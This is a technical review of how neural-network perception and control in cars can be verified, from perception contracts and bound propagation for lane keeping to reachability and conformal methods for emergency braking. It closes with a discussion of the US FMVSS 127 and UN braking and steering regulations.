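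The group then tested how often LaneNet's estimates fell inside the allowed region, using at least 300 simulated images per cell. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% did. Near the lane centre, very few did, because the requirement was that the car's error never grow, and any movement away from the exact centre increases it. A looser requirement removed that problem. The results stayed poor where the danger is real, with the car near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards.

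Even 90% is a weak basis for a guarantee. The simulated controller acted ten times a second, so a three-second drive involved 30 estimates. If each had an independent 90% chance of falling inside its circle, all 30 would do so in only 4% of such drives. An estimate outside its circle might not take the car out of its lane, but the proof does not cover that step.

Astorga and colleagues replaced the circles with sets of rules that can describe more complicated shapes. They learned the rules from 24,144 simulated images and divided the car's states into 40 regions. With the looser requirement and speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s, they found a contract for every region. In 30 regions, every training image had led to a safe action. In the other ten, some had led to unsafe actions, and LaneNet's mistakes there could lead the car off the road. During 800 new simulated drives, contracts of this kind correctly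 separated safe estimates from unsafe ones 99.9% of the time in the 30 regions and 88.6% of the time in the other ten.

One example shows why a contract is more useful than watching whether the car stays in its lane. On a three-lane road, LaneNet detected only two lanes, so a car in the right-hand lane behaved as if it were in the left-hand one and did not steer back towards its lane's centre. The mistake did no harm at low speed but would have broken the safety requirement at a higher speed, and the contract rejects the estimate in both cases.

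This evidence comes from simulation and easy driving conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier lane-keeping work as covering straight roads and a car with relatively simple dynamics.

Miao and colleagues apply the idea while the car is moving. Their software takes the network's estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested it on 45 simulated drives in which a car that used YOLO and LaneNet had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average. Nobody can prove that conformance holds, and the researchers link the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance.

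### Blending clear and degraded images

A contract requires an estimate, such as the distance from the lane centre, that can be compared with the true value. End-to-end steering networks provide no such estimate. For these networks, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) computes limits on the steering angle itself.

They used the driving simulator CARLA to model a Tesla Model 3 on two roads, a motorway-like loop (the "highway") and an urban main road with tighter corners (the "arterial"). A conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph, and the network only steered. On each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

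The simulator can draw the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. At each position *p*, the group blended the two images:

*x*ₚ(*s*) = *x*ₚ(clear) + *s* · (*x*ₚ(fog) − *x*ₚ(clear)), with *s* between 0 and 1.

Here *s* is the strength of the disturbance. Thousands of pixels change, but they all depend on this one unknown number, so bound propagation gives much tighter limits than it would if every pixel could vary separately. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) similarly uses blends of several images to check a network that locates landmarks on a parked aircraft.

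Ghalan's group had first tried a physical formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog images fairly well, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. Every method that replaces the camera with a model runs this risk, since an image can look right and still have the wrong effect on the network.

Blending has a similar weakness. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the share that gets through half-density fog is the square root of the share that gets through full fog. If full fog lets through 10% of the light from a distant lane line, half-density fog lets through 32%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps 55%. For a nearby line that keeps 90% in full fog, both figures are about 95%. The blend shows nearby lines correctly and distant ones far too clearly. A blend halfway between day and night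 mixes daylight with headlight beams. The bound covers every blend, but real fog of medium density may not be among them.

### How much steering error fits in a lane

The simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the car is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A centred car can therefore move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to either side before it crosses a line. Ghalan and colleagues converted this distance into a limit on steering.

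Suppose the front wheels point in the wrong direction by a constant small angle *Δδ*, in radians. A car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* then turns away from its lane at a rate of *vΔδ*/*L*. After *t* seconds, its heading is wrong by *vΔδt*/*L*, and it moves sideways at *v* times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over *T* seconds gives an offset of

*y* = *v*²*T*²*Δδ*/2*L*.

Setting *y* to 0.668 metres gives the largest error that the lane can absorb:

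*Δδ* = 2*L* · 0.668 / (*v*²*T*²).

The wheelbase is 3.005 metres, the speed is 8.94 m/s, and the reaction horizon, *T*, is 1.85 seconds. These values give a tolerance of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120 on its scale.

The tolerance falls with the square of the speed, because a faster car turns off course more quickly and the same heading error also carries it sideways more quickly. With the same horizon, the tolerance is 0.37 degrees at 30 mph, 0.21 at 40 and 0.09 at 60. The limits on the network's output do not change, because the images are the same at any speed. A network whose error uses half the tolerance at 20 mph would exceed it at 30 mph. The highway certificates apply at 20 mph, far below normal highway speed.

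### Certified and driven results

The verifier examined one position every eight control steps (1.6 seconds, or 14 metres), which gave 133 positions on the arterial. At each position, it divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces and computed how far the steering could move from the network's output on the clear image. The group averaged these deviations over the lap and certified the network if the average stayed within ±0.0120 for every choice of strengths, including choices that differed from position to position.

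They also drove three laps in each combination. The table gives the greatest distance from the lane centre, which must not exceed 0.67 metres, and the result of the proof. The clear column has no proof result because the verifier would be comparing the clear images with themselves.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
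| Highway, all conditions | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The verdict matched how the network drove in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial cases. No certified network left its lane, but the arterial network trained in all conditions reached 0.67 metres in low sun, which used up the entire margin.

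In the two mismatches, the arterial network trained in all conditions kept its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. This was not due to imprecision in the verifier, because Ghalan and colleagues found actual combinations of strengths that pushed the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. In these combinations, however, the fog or darkness has to change every 14 metres, always to the strength that pushes the car the same way. No single strength applied to the whole lap exceeded the tolerance.

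With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, one can find the worst combination in 1,330 runs of the network. An average is largest when each of its terms is largest, so it is enough to test the ten strengths at each position separately. The group therefore overstates the difficulty when it stresses that there are 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive or even sample. Bound propagation is still useful for a narrower purpose, which is to give certainty about the strengths between the ten.

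### Why did the full-fog laps fail?

The arterial network trained only in clear conditions had an average steering error of 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun. A check at full strength alone would have certified it for both conditions, yet it left the lane on every lap in both. The error was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at 0.41 of full fog and 1.87 times at 0.60 of full low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed between the test cases.

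The network's possible weakness at blend strengths of 0.41 and 0.60 does not explain the failures observed on the laps, so something else must have contributed. The group drove the laps at full strength, and the network never received an image blended at either value. The researchers plan to drive under such conditions.

One possible cause is the averaging. A network that steers 0.05 too far left for half a lap and 0.05 too far right for the other half has an average error of zero, so it passes. But 0.05 is about four times the tolerance, and by the formula above, an error that large would take the car out of its lane in less than a second. The 133 positions span about three and a half minutes of driving, while the tolerance assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds.

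Ghalan's group chose the average because their first criterion, the single worst image, had rejected networks that drove well. An average over 1.85 seconds would fit the derivation better, but the car covers only about 16.5 metres in that time, so each window would contain one or two of the positions they checked.

The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. On the arterial, the clear-trained network was up to 0.42 metres off centre even in clear conditions, which left as little as 37% of the margin, or 0.25 metres. The error of 0.69 in full fog is well over that reduced limit, and the error of 0.37 in low sun is right at it. This comparison is too strict for most of the lap because it uses the worst point, but a car can leave its lane at a single corner.

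Errors may also compound in the closed loop. The verifier checked images from fixed positions along the route, not the views from a car that steering errors in fog have already moved sideways. A proof of forward invariance would have to cover every state the car could reach, and this bound does not. The certificate proves a limit on the network's output for a stated set of images. The further claim that the car stays in its lane is an engineering argument supported by simulated laps.

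### A horizon fitted to one road

That argument depends heavily on *T*, because the tolerance shrinks with the square of *T*. The formula assumes that the steering error persists unchanged, but a working network corrects the drift. *T* has to make up for this simplification, so Ghalan and colleagues could not derive it from the car's mechanics. Instead, they fitted it to the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway. The formula therefore agrees with the highway results partly because it was fitted to them. The arterial results are the better test, because the researchers reused the same value of *T* there.

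The highway verdicts stay the same across a range of horizons in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest. This range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver. The arterial results are more sensitive to the horizon. With a horizon of 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the clear-trained network's result at its worst single strength of fog would be within the tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, the combinations that made the other network lose its certificates in fog and at night would reach only about 0.8 of the tolerance, but the clear-trained network's worst result in low sun would still be 1.2 times the tolerance.

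### Networks small enough to check

The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888. Ghalan and colleagues kept them small because bound propagation takes more computation as networks grow. They first trained a larger network, modelled on NVIDIA's 2016 PilotNet design, with about 107,000 ReLU neurons, and then trained the smaller ones to imitate it. The largest network they checked is therefore about the size of PilotNet.

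Carmakers do not publish the size of their networks, so we cannot compare the study's networks exactly with production systems. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about nine million such neurons when it processes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, roughly 90 times as many as the largest network in the study. A modern driving system that processes several cameras at once is probably larger still.

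Depth is a problem as well as size. Arranging the same number of neurons in more layers made the computed limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. The networks in this study had five layers, while LaneNet contains two parts of 18 layers each. Perception contracts avoid this problem and work for a network of any size because they only sample its estimates, but they test conformance instead of proving it.

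A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. When Ghalan's group trained 16 more networks for all conditions on the arterial, none passed a stricter driving test, and every one that reached the fog laps failed there. A carmaker would have to compute the limits again after each software update. For networks this small, that takes a few minutes per condition on one graphics processor. An outside assessor could repeat the calculation only if the carmaker handed over the weights.

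## What can be proved when a neural network brakes from camera images?

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 51.6 metres to stop. Suppose its camera system overestimates every gap by 10%, and the software triggers braking only when the estimate falls to 51.6 metres. The true gap is then 46.9 metres, which is 4.7 metres too short, so the car hits the obstacle at √(2 · 8 · 4.7), or about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). Better measurements later in the stop would not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

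Even small errors matter because the impact speed grows with the square root of the missing stopping distance. Overestimating the distance to the obstacle by 1% leaves the car half a metre too little room to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 2.9 m/s. If engineers knew the estimate was never more than 10% too high, they could make the car brake at an estimated 56.7 metres, and it would provably stop in time. Such a limit is hard to find for a neural network. Researchers have computed how a network responds to generated images, searched for the worst effect of an assumed error, and estimated error limits from test data.

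### Following a range of states through the loop

Closed-loop reachability tracks all the states that a car could be in, step by step. Take a car 30.0 to 30.6 metres from a stopped vehicle, travelling at 9.9 to 10.2 m/s, whose software updates the brakes every 0.05 seconds. One step of the calculation goes as follows:

1. The start set is this box of distances and speeds.
2. A generator network, which draws an image for a given distance, replaces the camera. The image set contains everything it can draw for distances in the box.
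3. Bound propagation computes the range of commands that the control network could give for these images. Suppose they produce decelerations of 4 to 6 m/s².
4. The software updates the car's state. The car covers 0.495 to 0.51 metres and loses 0.2 to 0.3 m/s, so the new box runs from 29.49 to 30.105 metres and from 9.6 to 10.0 m/s.

The new box becomes the starting set for the next step. The proof succeeds if, in every case, the speed reaches zero before the distance does. Joining the generator to the control network gives a single network that existing tools can analyse, as *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* showed for aircraft.

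In this example, the speed range has widened from 0.3 to 0.4 m/s. Some of that widening may not be real, because the calculation combines the weakest braking with the fastest car even if the network always brakes harder at higher speeds. Many methods also round each box outwards to a fixed grid to keep the number of cases finite. On a grid of 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s, the new box overlaps four cells, so the software must follow all four. This over-approximation never makes an unsafe car look safe, but it grows with each step and can make it impossible to prove that a safe car is safe.

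### The emergency braking benchmark

Cai, Fan and Bak applied this method to emergency braking in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s and must stop before reaching it. The generator produces a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image from the distance and four latent variables, which are extra inputs that vary the picture. The control network estimates the distance from the image and combines it with the car's exact speed to set the braking force.

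The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each. For 3,463 cells, some of the simulations ended in collisions. They looked for proofs for the remaining cells.

The analysis proved nothing when it rounded to the grid after every step, even for a car almost 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. The car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but this takes part of the box into the next cell, and rounding then adds the whole cell. In the calculation, the car can therefore advance 60 centimetres every 0.05 seconds, or 12 m/s. Rounding also restores its possible speed to as much as 0.3 m/s each time, so the analysis can never prove that it stops.

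Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. Two steps gave proofs for 384 cells, and three steps for 2,669. Updating the brakes less often also helped, because the car moves further between roundings. It made the car slightly less safe in simulation but much easier to prove safe:

| Brake updates and method | Collisions in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
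|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second, three steps joined | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 20 per second, after CLIPPER | 3,463 | 3,785 | 2,752 |
| 10 per second, three steps joined | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 per second, three steps joined | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours, or about 15 days on one machine. For a controller with transformer layers, the analysis took nearly ten times as long.

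CLIPPER, in the second row, is a tool from September 2026 that extends the bound propagation and case-splitting of α,β-CROWN to cover the network and the car's motion together. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used it on the 3,868 undecided cells. The image experiments took 120 GPU-hours on different hardware, so the two times are not directly comparable.

Of the 1,116 cells with new proofs, only 11 required CLIPPER's analysis of the network. For the other 1,105, Akinwande and colleagues needed only a simple argument about motion. The simulated car slows down through drag even with its brakes off, and from these cells drag alone would stop it in time.

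We may learn equally little about the network from the earlier proofs at 20 updates per second. The benchmark's published constants make sense only if they give the fraction of the 30 m/s maximum speed that the car loses in each step. Otherwise, the car would need almost 40 metres to stop from 1 m/s at full braking. On this reading, the car slows at about 2.5 m/s² with the brakes off and 7.9 m/s² at full braking. Drag alone would then stop it in time from about 3,780 cells, almost exactly the number proved safe. At 10 m/s, for example, the car needs 20 metres to stop without braking and about six at full braking. Most of the undecided states lie between the two stopping distances for their speed, where the outcome depends on what the network does.

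The proofs at 10 and 5 updates per second cover far more cells than drag alone can account for, so they do establish something about the network's braking.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other tools only on benchmarks whose networks receive exact measurements instead of images. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA eight, immrax seven, and three other tools four each. CORA often computed tighter limits than CLIPPER. On an adaptive cruise control problem, CLIPPER took half a second, four of the other tools took between 10 and 111 seconds, and the fifth failed.

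### What the generator leaves out

This generator produces only images of a stopped vehicle at a given distance, so even a proof for every cell would not cover a pedestrian, a car cutting in, or a pattern projected onto the vehicle ahead.

The proofs also cover very little of the variety in the images the generator can produce. Its published design draws the four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. All four would fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proofs cover something close to a single image for each distance.

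Weather can make a large difference, as tests of an earlier version of this braking system showed. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) trained its distance network in the CARLA driving simulator with at most light rain. In those conditions, the network's average error was 0.56 metres. In one test with heavier rain, which changed only the camera images and not the tyres' grip, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

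There is little evidence that the generator covers real images. Cai and colleagues show only a few generated images beside originals, and the originals also appear to come from a simulator. A useful test would be to take new photographs at known distances and count how often the network's braking command falls outside the range computed for the generator. The generated images would not have to look like the photographs, since the proof depends only on the braking commands.

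### Searching for the worst error

Another approach leaves out the images and assumes only that the estimated state differs from the true one by at most a stated amount. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute the worst harm that a sequence of such errors could cause.

Let *l*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, such as the remaining gap, which is zero at a collision. Let *V*(*x*, *t*) be the smallest margin that any permitted errors could cause between time *t* and the end of the period. At the end, *V* equals *l*. The software then works backwards in short steps of length Δ:

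*V*(*x*, *t*) = min{ *l*(*x*), min over *e* of *V*(*x* + Δ·*f*(*x*, *π*(*x* + *e*)), *t* + Δ) }.

Here *e* is the error, *π* is the controller, which receives the estimate *x* + *e*, and *f* gives the rate at which the car's state actually changes. If *V* is positive, no permitted errors can cause a crash. As Δ shrinks, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation that the method is named after.

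In the 25 m/s example, the worst error always overstates the gap. With a neural network, the worst error can be harder to guess. For instance, a slightly lower estimate might make the network release the brakes. Random tests can miss such cases. For a simulated rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 random trials from each state and still missed many unsafe states. In another rover test, NNV, a tool that follows sets of states step by step, marked a potentially unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

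The group did not test braking. Its other example was an aircraft that steers along a runway at 5 m/s using a camera. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if every error stayed within a bound that covered 99.68% of the measured errors. That percentage is not the probability of staying on the runway. At 20 images per second, an error outside the bound would occur about every 16 seconds on average. One such error might do no harm, but the proof would no longer apply.

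The same calculation should be quick for a braking problem with only distance and speed, because a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four. The calculation would still need an error bound obtained by another method.

### Error limits from test data

Conformal prediction uses data to derive an error limit that holds with a stated probability. Suppose engineers record a network's errors on 99 images that it was not trained on. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the images are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 images is equally likely.

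Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, applied this to the gap ahead, which three networks estimated from two simulated cameras. They used 10,000 images to set the limits. If *α* is the permitted failure rate, their guarantees are:

- For one new image, the true gap lies within the computed interval with probability at least 1 − *α*.
- For the gap and the closing speed together, the probability is at least 1 − 2*α*, because the speed estimate needs a second image and either interval can fail.
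- For a three-second driving plan, the probability of keeping the safety limits is also at least 1 − 2*α*, provided that the lead car holds its speed.

The second and third guarantees fall to 60% with 80% intervals, a level at which the group tested the gap estimates. The third also stops applying when the lead car brakes, which is when the driver needs it most.

These probabilities are averages over all images. If 5% of images show heavy rain, a 95% interval could be wrong on all of those and still be correct on 95% of images overall. The controller also chooses a new confidence level for each image, but the theorem requires a level fixed in advance. The safety probability it displays is therefore an indicator, not a strict guarantee.

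Engineers can use the same ranking to set the threshold for a warning. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) used it to limit missed warnings in a driver-alert system. According to a survey, *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), fewer than 1% of alerts were false positives. The guarantee covers missed warnings, not whether the driver reacts in time.

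### From one image to a whole stop

As with perception contracts for steering, a high success rate on single images does not guarantee success over a whole run. A three-second stop at 20 images per second involves 60 estimates. To guarantee all 60 with 99% probability, the simplest method would require 99.98% probability for each image, which could make the intervals too wide to be useful.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead calibrates on complete runs. It sets separate error limits for different regions of the state space, since a camera may blur at high speed, and uses these limits in a reachability calculation. The resulting probability applies to a whole run of fixed length whose starting state is drawn in the same way as those in the data. The method was tested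 on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, but not on emergency braking.

The behavior of the car ahead is also uncertain. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) assumes that the gap is known exactly and estimates a limit on the lead car's acceleration from samples. Its guarantee contains two probabilities. The first is the chance that the following car stays safe for a set number of steps, given the lead car's random accelerations. The second is the confidence that the calibration samples were good enough for the first to hold.

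In 10,000 simulated trials, 99.97% met the safety target, compared with the required 85%. On average, the method also allowed 5.9 m/s² more acceleration than a worst-case rule. But it would need more than 900,000 samples to guarantee, with 85% confidence, a 95% chance of staying safe for 30 steps. It also assumes that the lead car's acceleration at each step is independent of its acceleration at the previous step. In real traffic, a car that is braking hard will probably still be braking hard a tenth of a second later, so dangerous accelerations occur several steps in a row.

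### When conditions change

All the images that Li and colleagues used for calibration showed the same model of car at noon in clear weather. When they tested the system in heavy rain, at night and under digital attacks, the intervals became wider. This gives the controller a useful warning, but the intervals are not guaranteed to be wide enough, because the test images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker, for example, chooses images that the network misjudges instead of drawing them at random.

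Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, discuss two extensions. Robust conformal prediction allows the data to change by up to a stated amount, but engineers have to know that amount. Adaptive conformal prediction makes no such assumption. It adjusts the permitted failure rate *δₜ* after every prediction:

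*δₜ*₊₁ = *δₜ* + *γ*(*δ* − *eₜ*).

Here *δ* is the target failure rate, *γ* sets the speed of adjustment, and *eₜ* is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower. To apply the rule, the car must obtain the true value afterwards.

This guarantees only the average failure rate over a long period. With *δ* at 5% and *γ* at 0.01, the average after *T* predictions is within 96/*T* of the target. At 20 predictions per second, it takes eight minutes to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. A three-second stop includes only 60 predictions, so 96/*T* is 1.6 and every interval could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

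A car can also use conformal scores to detect that conditions have changed. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* tested a detector that compares each new image with the calibration images and raises an alarm when too many look unusual. In 200 simulated approaches, the detector caught all 92 in which the rain became heavier than in training, with at most two false alarms in the other 108. Detection took an average of 0.6 to 1 second, depending on the detector's settings. At 25 m/s, the car travels 15 to 26 metres in that time, up to half the distance it needs to stop.

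## What do official tests demand of braking and lane keeping, and do cars pass?

Nobody has proved that a production car will brake correctly for every possible image from its camera. Governments therefore test the whole car by driving it at a dummy and checking whether it stops. The United States has a strict standard, FMVSS 127, but carmakers don't have to meet it until September 2029. In November 2026, the regulator NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline to 2031 because cars from the 2025 model year had trouble at high speed and in low light.

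### The US braking standard

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes three situations in which a car approaches another vehicle in its lane. In each, the car must warn the driver, brake by itself and avoid any contact. In some tests, the tester also presses the brake pedal, about one second after the warning.

| Vehicle ahead | Test speeds, car brakes alone | Test speeds, driver also brakes |
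|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, from 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The standard's best-known figure, 100 km/h (62 mph), therefore applies only when the driver helps, and the limit without help is 80 km/h (50 mph). The system must also operate at speeds up to 145 km/h (90 mph), but above 100 km/h no test checks whether it prevents a collision.

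In the hardest version of the third test, both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the lead vehicle brakes at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). To avoid a collision, a following car that can brake at 8 m/s² must reach that deceleration within about 1.4 seconds after the lead vehicle starts to slow. In that time, its system has to detect the change, warn the driver and build brake pressure.

Automatic emergency braking must operate for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h (45 mph). 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists test scenarios with adults and children crossing the road, a person standing in it and a person walking along it. Testers repeat some of these in near-total darkness, at 0.2 lux or less, first with low beams and then with high beams. They test in darkness because 77% of American pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, according to the Federal Register.

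Two further tests check for false activations. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks, and then between two parked vehicles. In both tests, automatic braking may add at most 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. The standard allows an off switch only in police vehicles, though the system may turn itself off in a few situations, such as towing.

### The dispute over "no contact"

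Carmakers object most to the rule that the car may never touch the target. NHTSA (2024) answered their petitions, including one from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main American association. The Alliance argued that no car in NHTSA's own 2020 research had met all the requirements. It added that only one of the 2023 models NHTSA tested against a vehicle ahead had avoided contact at every speed and in every situation, though not on every run of the hardest test.

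NHTSA replied that the successful car cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it for the standard. The agency also cited IIHS results in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. The law allows NHTSA to set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology, so it can set a standard even if not all of today's cars pass it.

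The rise to 56% is impressive, but it applies to only one kind of test. A car needs 31% more distance to stop from 80 km/h than from 70 km/h, and a stationary car is easier to see than a pedestrian at night.

The carmakers also asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h, or to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests. The first would have relaxed the braking requirement only slightly, because a car braking at 8 m/s² loses its last 10 km/h in half a metre.

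Small differences in timing matter more. In NHTSA's research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds, according to the Alliance. At 40 km/h, a car covers 1.7 metres in that time. A car set to stop just short of the target would hit it at about 19 km/h if it braked 0.15 seconds late. NHTSA may also test a car as often as it likes, and a car that succeeds in 99% of runs has an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20. To be confident of passing, a carmaker has to make the car brake earlier than it usually needs to.

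### Would stricter braking cause other crashes?

The industry says earlier braking will cause trouble. *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) describes objections from the Alliance, Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch, among others. The Alliance expects "new incremental rear-end collisions", in which drivers hit a car that brakes unexpectedly.

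The mechanics support part of this argument. A car that decelerates at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle at 40 km/h, and at least 1.4 seconds before at 80 km/h. Swerving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 40 km/h, the system can therefore wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve. At 80 km/h, it has to brake half a second before that point, so it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to steer round the obstacle. The Alliance counts such cases too, as "perceived false positives".

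It is much less clear how many crashes would follow. The regulator was already dealing with false activations before the standard. Boigon reports 12 NHTSA investigations of emergency braking since 2014, seven of them open in August 2024, and 28 recalls involving forward collision avoidance. But those cases concern faults in existing systems, and a system with better sensors might brake earlier and still make fewer mistakes. Bosch supported the rulemaking but doubted that cars could always avoid pedestrians. IIHS wanted an earlier deadline than 2029. The motoring organisation AAA backed the no-contact rule, as did the sensor makers Adasky and Luminar, which stood to gain from it.

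Passing the two false-activation tests does not show that a car will avoid braking needlessly on the road. The tests cover a steel plate and parked cars, whereas drivers who complained about phantom braking in Teslas often described sunshine and shadows on the road. The test conditions also forbid driving under bridges or overhead signs, so a car that brakes for bridges could pass. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Boigon that NHTSA would struggle to identify the conditions in which new technology fails until the agency had data from the road.

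### From lawsuit to proposed delay

NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking rule in May 2024, and in November it rejected most of the industry's requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) called the decision "Wrong on the merits" and "Wrong on the science". The Alliance then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

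*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes what happened next. The Alliance filed its case on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules, and according to a Federal Register notice, the November changes would not take effect until 20 March. In February, the court suspended the case at the government's request, and no party objected. The deadline for carmakers did not change, but in March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing to give them two more years.

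The proposal of 24 November 2026 would move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement includes no pass rates or impact speeds, so readers can't tell how serious the failures were. A car that touches the target at 5 km/h and one that never brakes both count as failures.

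The public can comment for 60 days after publication, and NHTSA has asked for data on false positives and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay". The group points out that carmakers had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce self-driving cars faster, since those cars depend on automatic braking.

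The 90% figure shows that carmakers can fit AEB, but not that their systems can stop a car from 80 km/h, or for a pedestrian in the dark. The regulator's tests are more relevant to that question. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. At that rate, a two-year delay would lead to more than 720 additional deaths, although the number will be lower if carmakers keep improving their systems without a mandate.

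### UN rules for braking and steering

Many countries outside the United States, including those of the European Union, apply regulations agreed at the United Nations. Four of these deal with emergency braking and steering:

| UN Regulation | Function | Main limit | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | Emergency braking | Avoid a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h | Drive as normal |
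| 79 | Lane-keeping assistance | Sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s² | Keep hands on the wheel |
| 171 | Combined steering and speed assistance | Depends on the manoeuvre | Watch the road |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping (level 3) | 60 km/h at first, 130 km/h since a 2022 amendment | Take over when asked |

UN Regulation 152 is much milder than FMVSS 127. Stopping from 80 km/h takes four times the distance of stopping from 40 km/h, and above 40 km/h the regulation allows a collision at reduced speed. A car travelling at 60 km/h, for example, may still hit a stationary vehicle at 35 km/h. The regulation also lets testers repeat a failed run, a kind of tolerance that NHTSA refused.

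Regulation 79 limits how hard lane-keeping assistance may steer, so that a driver can overpower it. Because lateral acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², the system may not steer through bends with a radius below about 435 metres at 130 km/h. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must show a warning within 15 seconds.

Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers more capable systems that still need a driver's supervision. It puts more weight on the driver's attention and requires the car to prompt a driver who has looked away from the road for about five seconds. Later changes allowed the system to begin manoeuvres itself on motorways.

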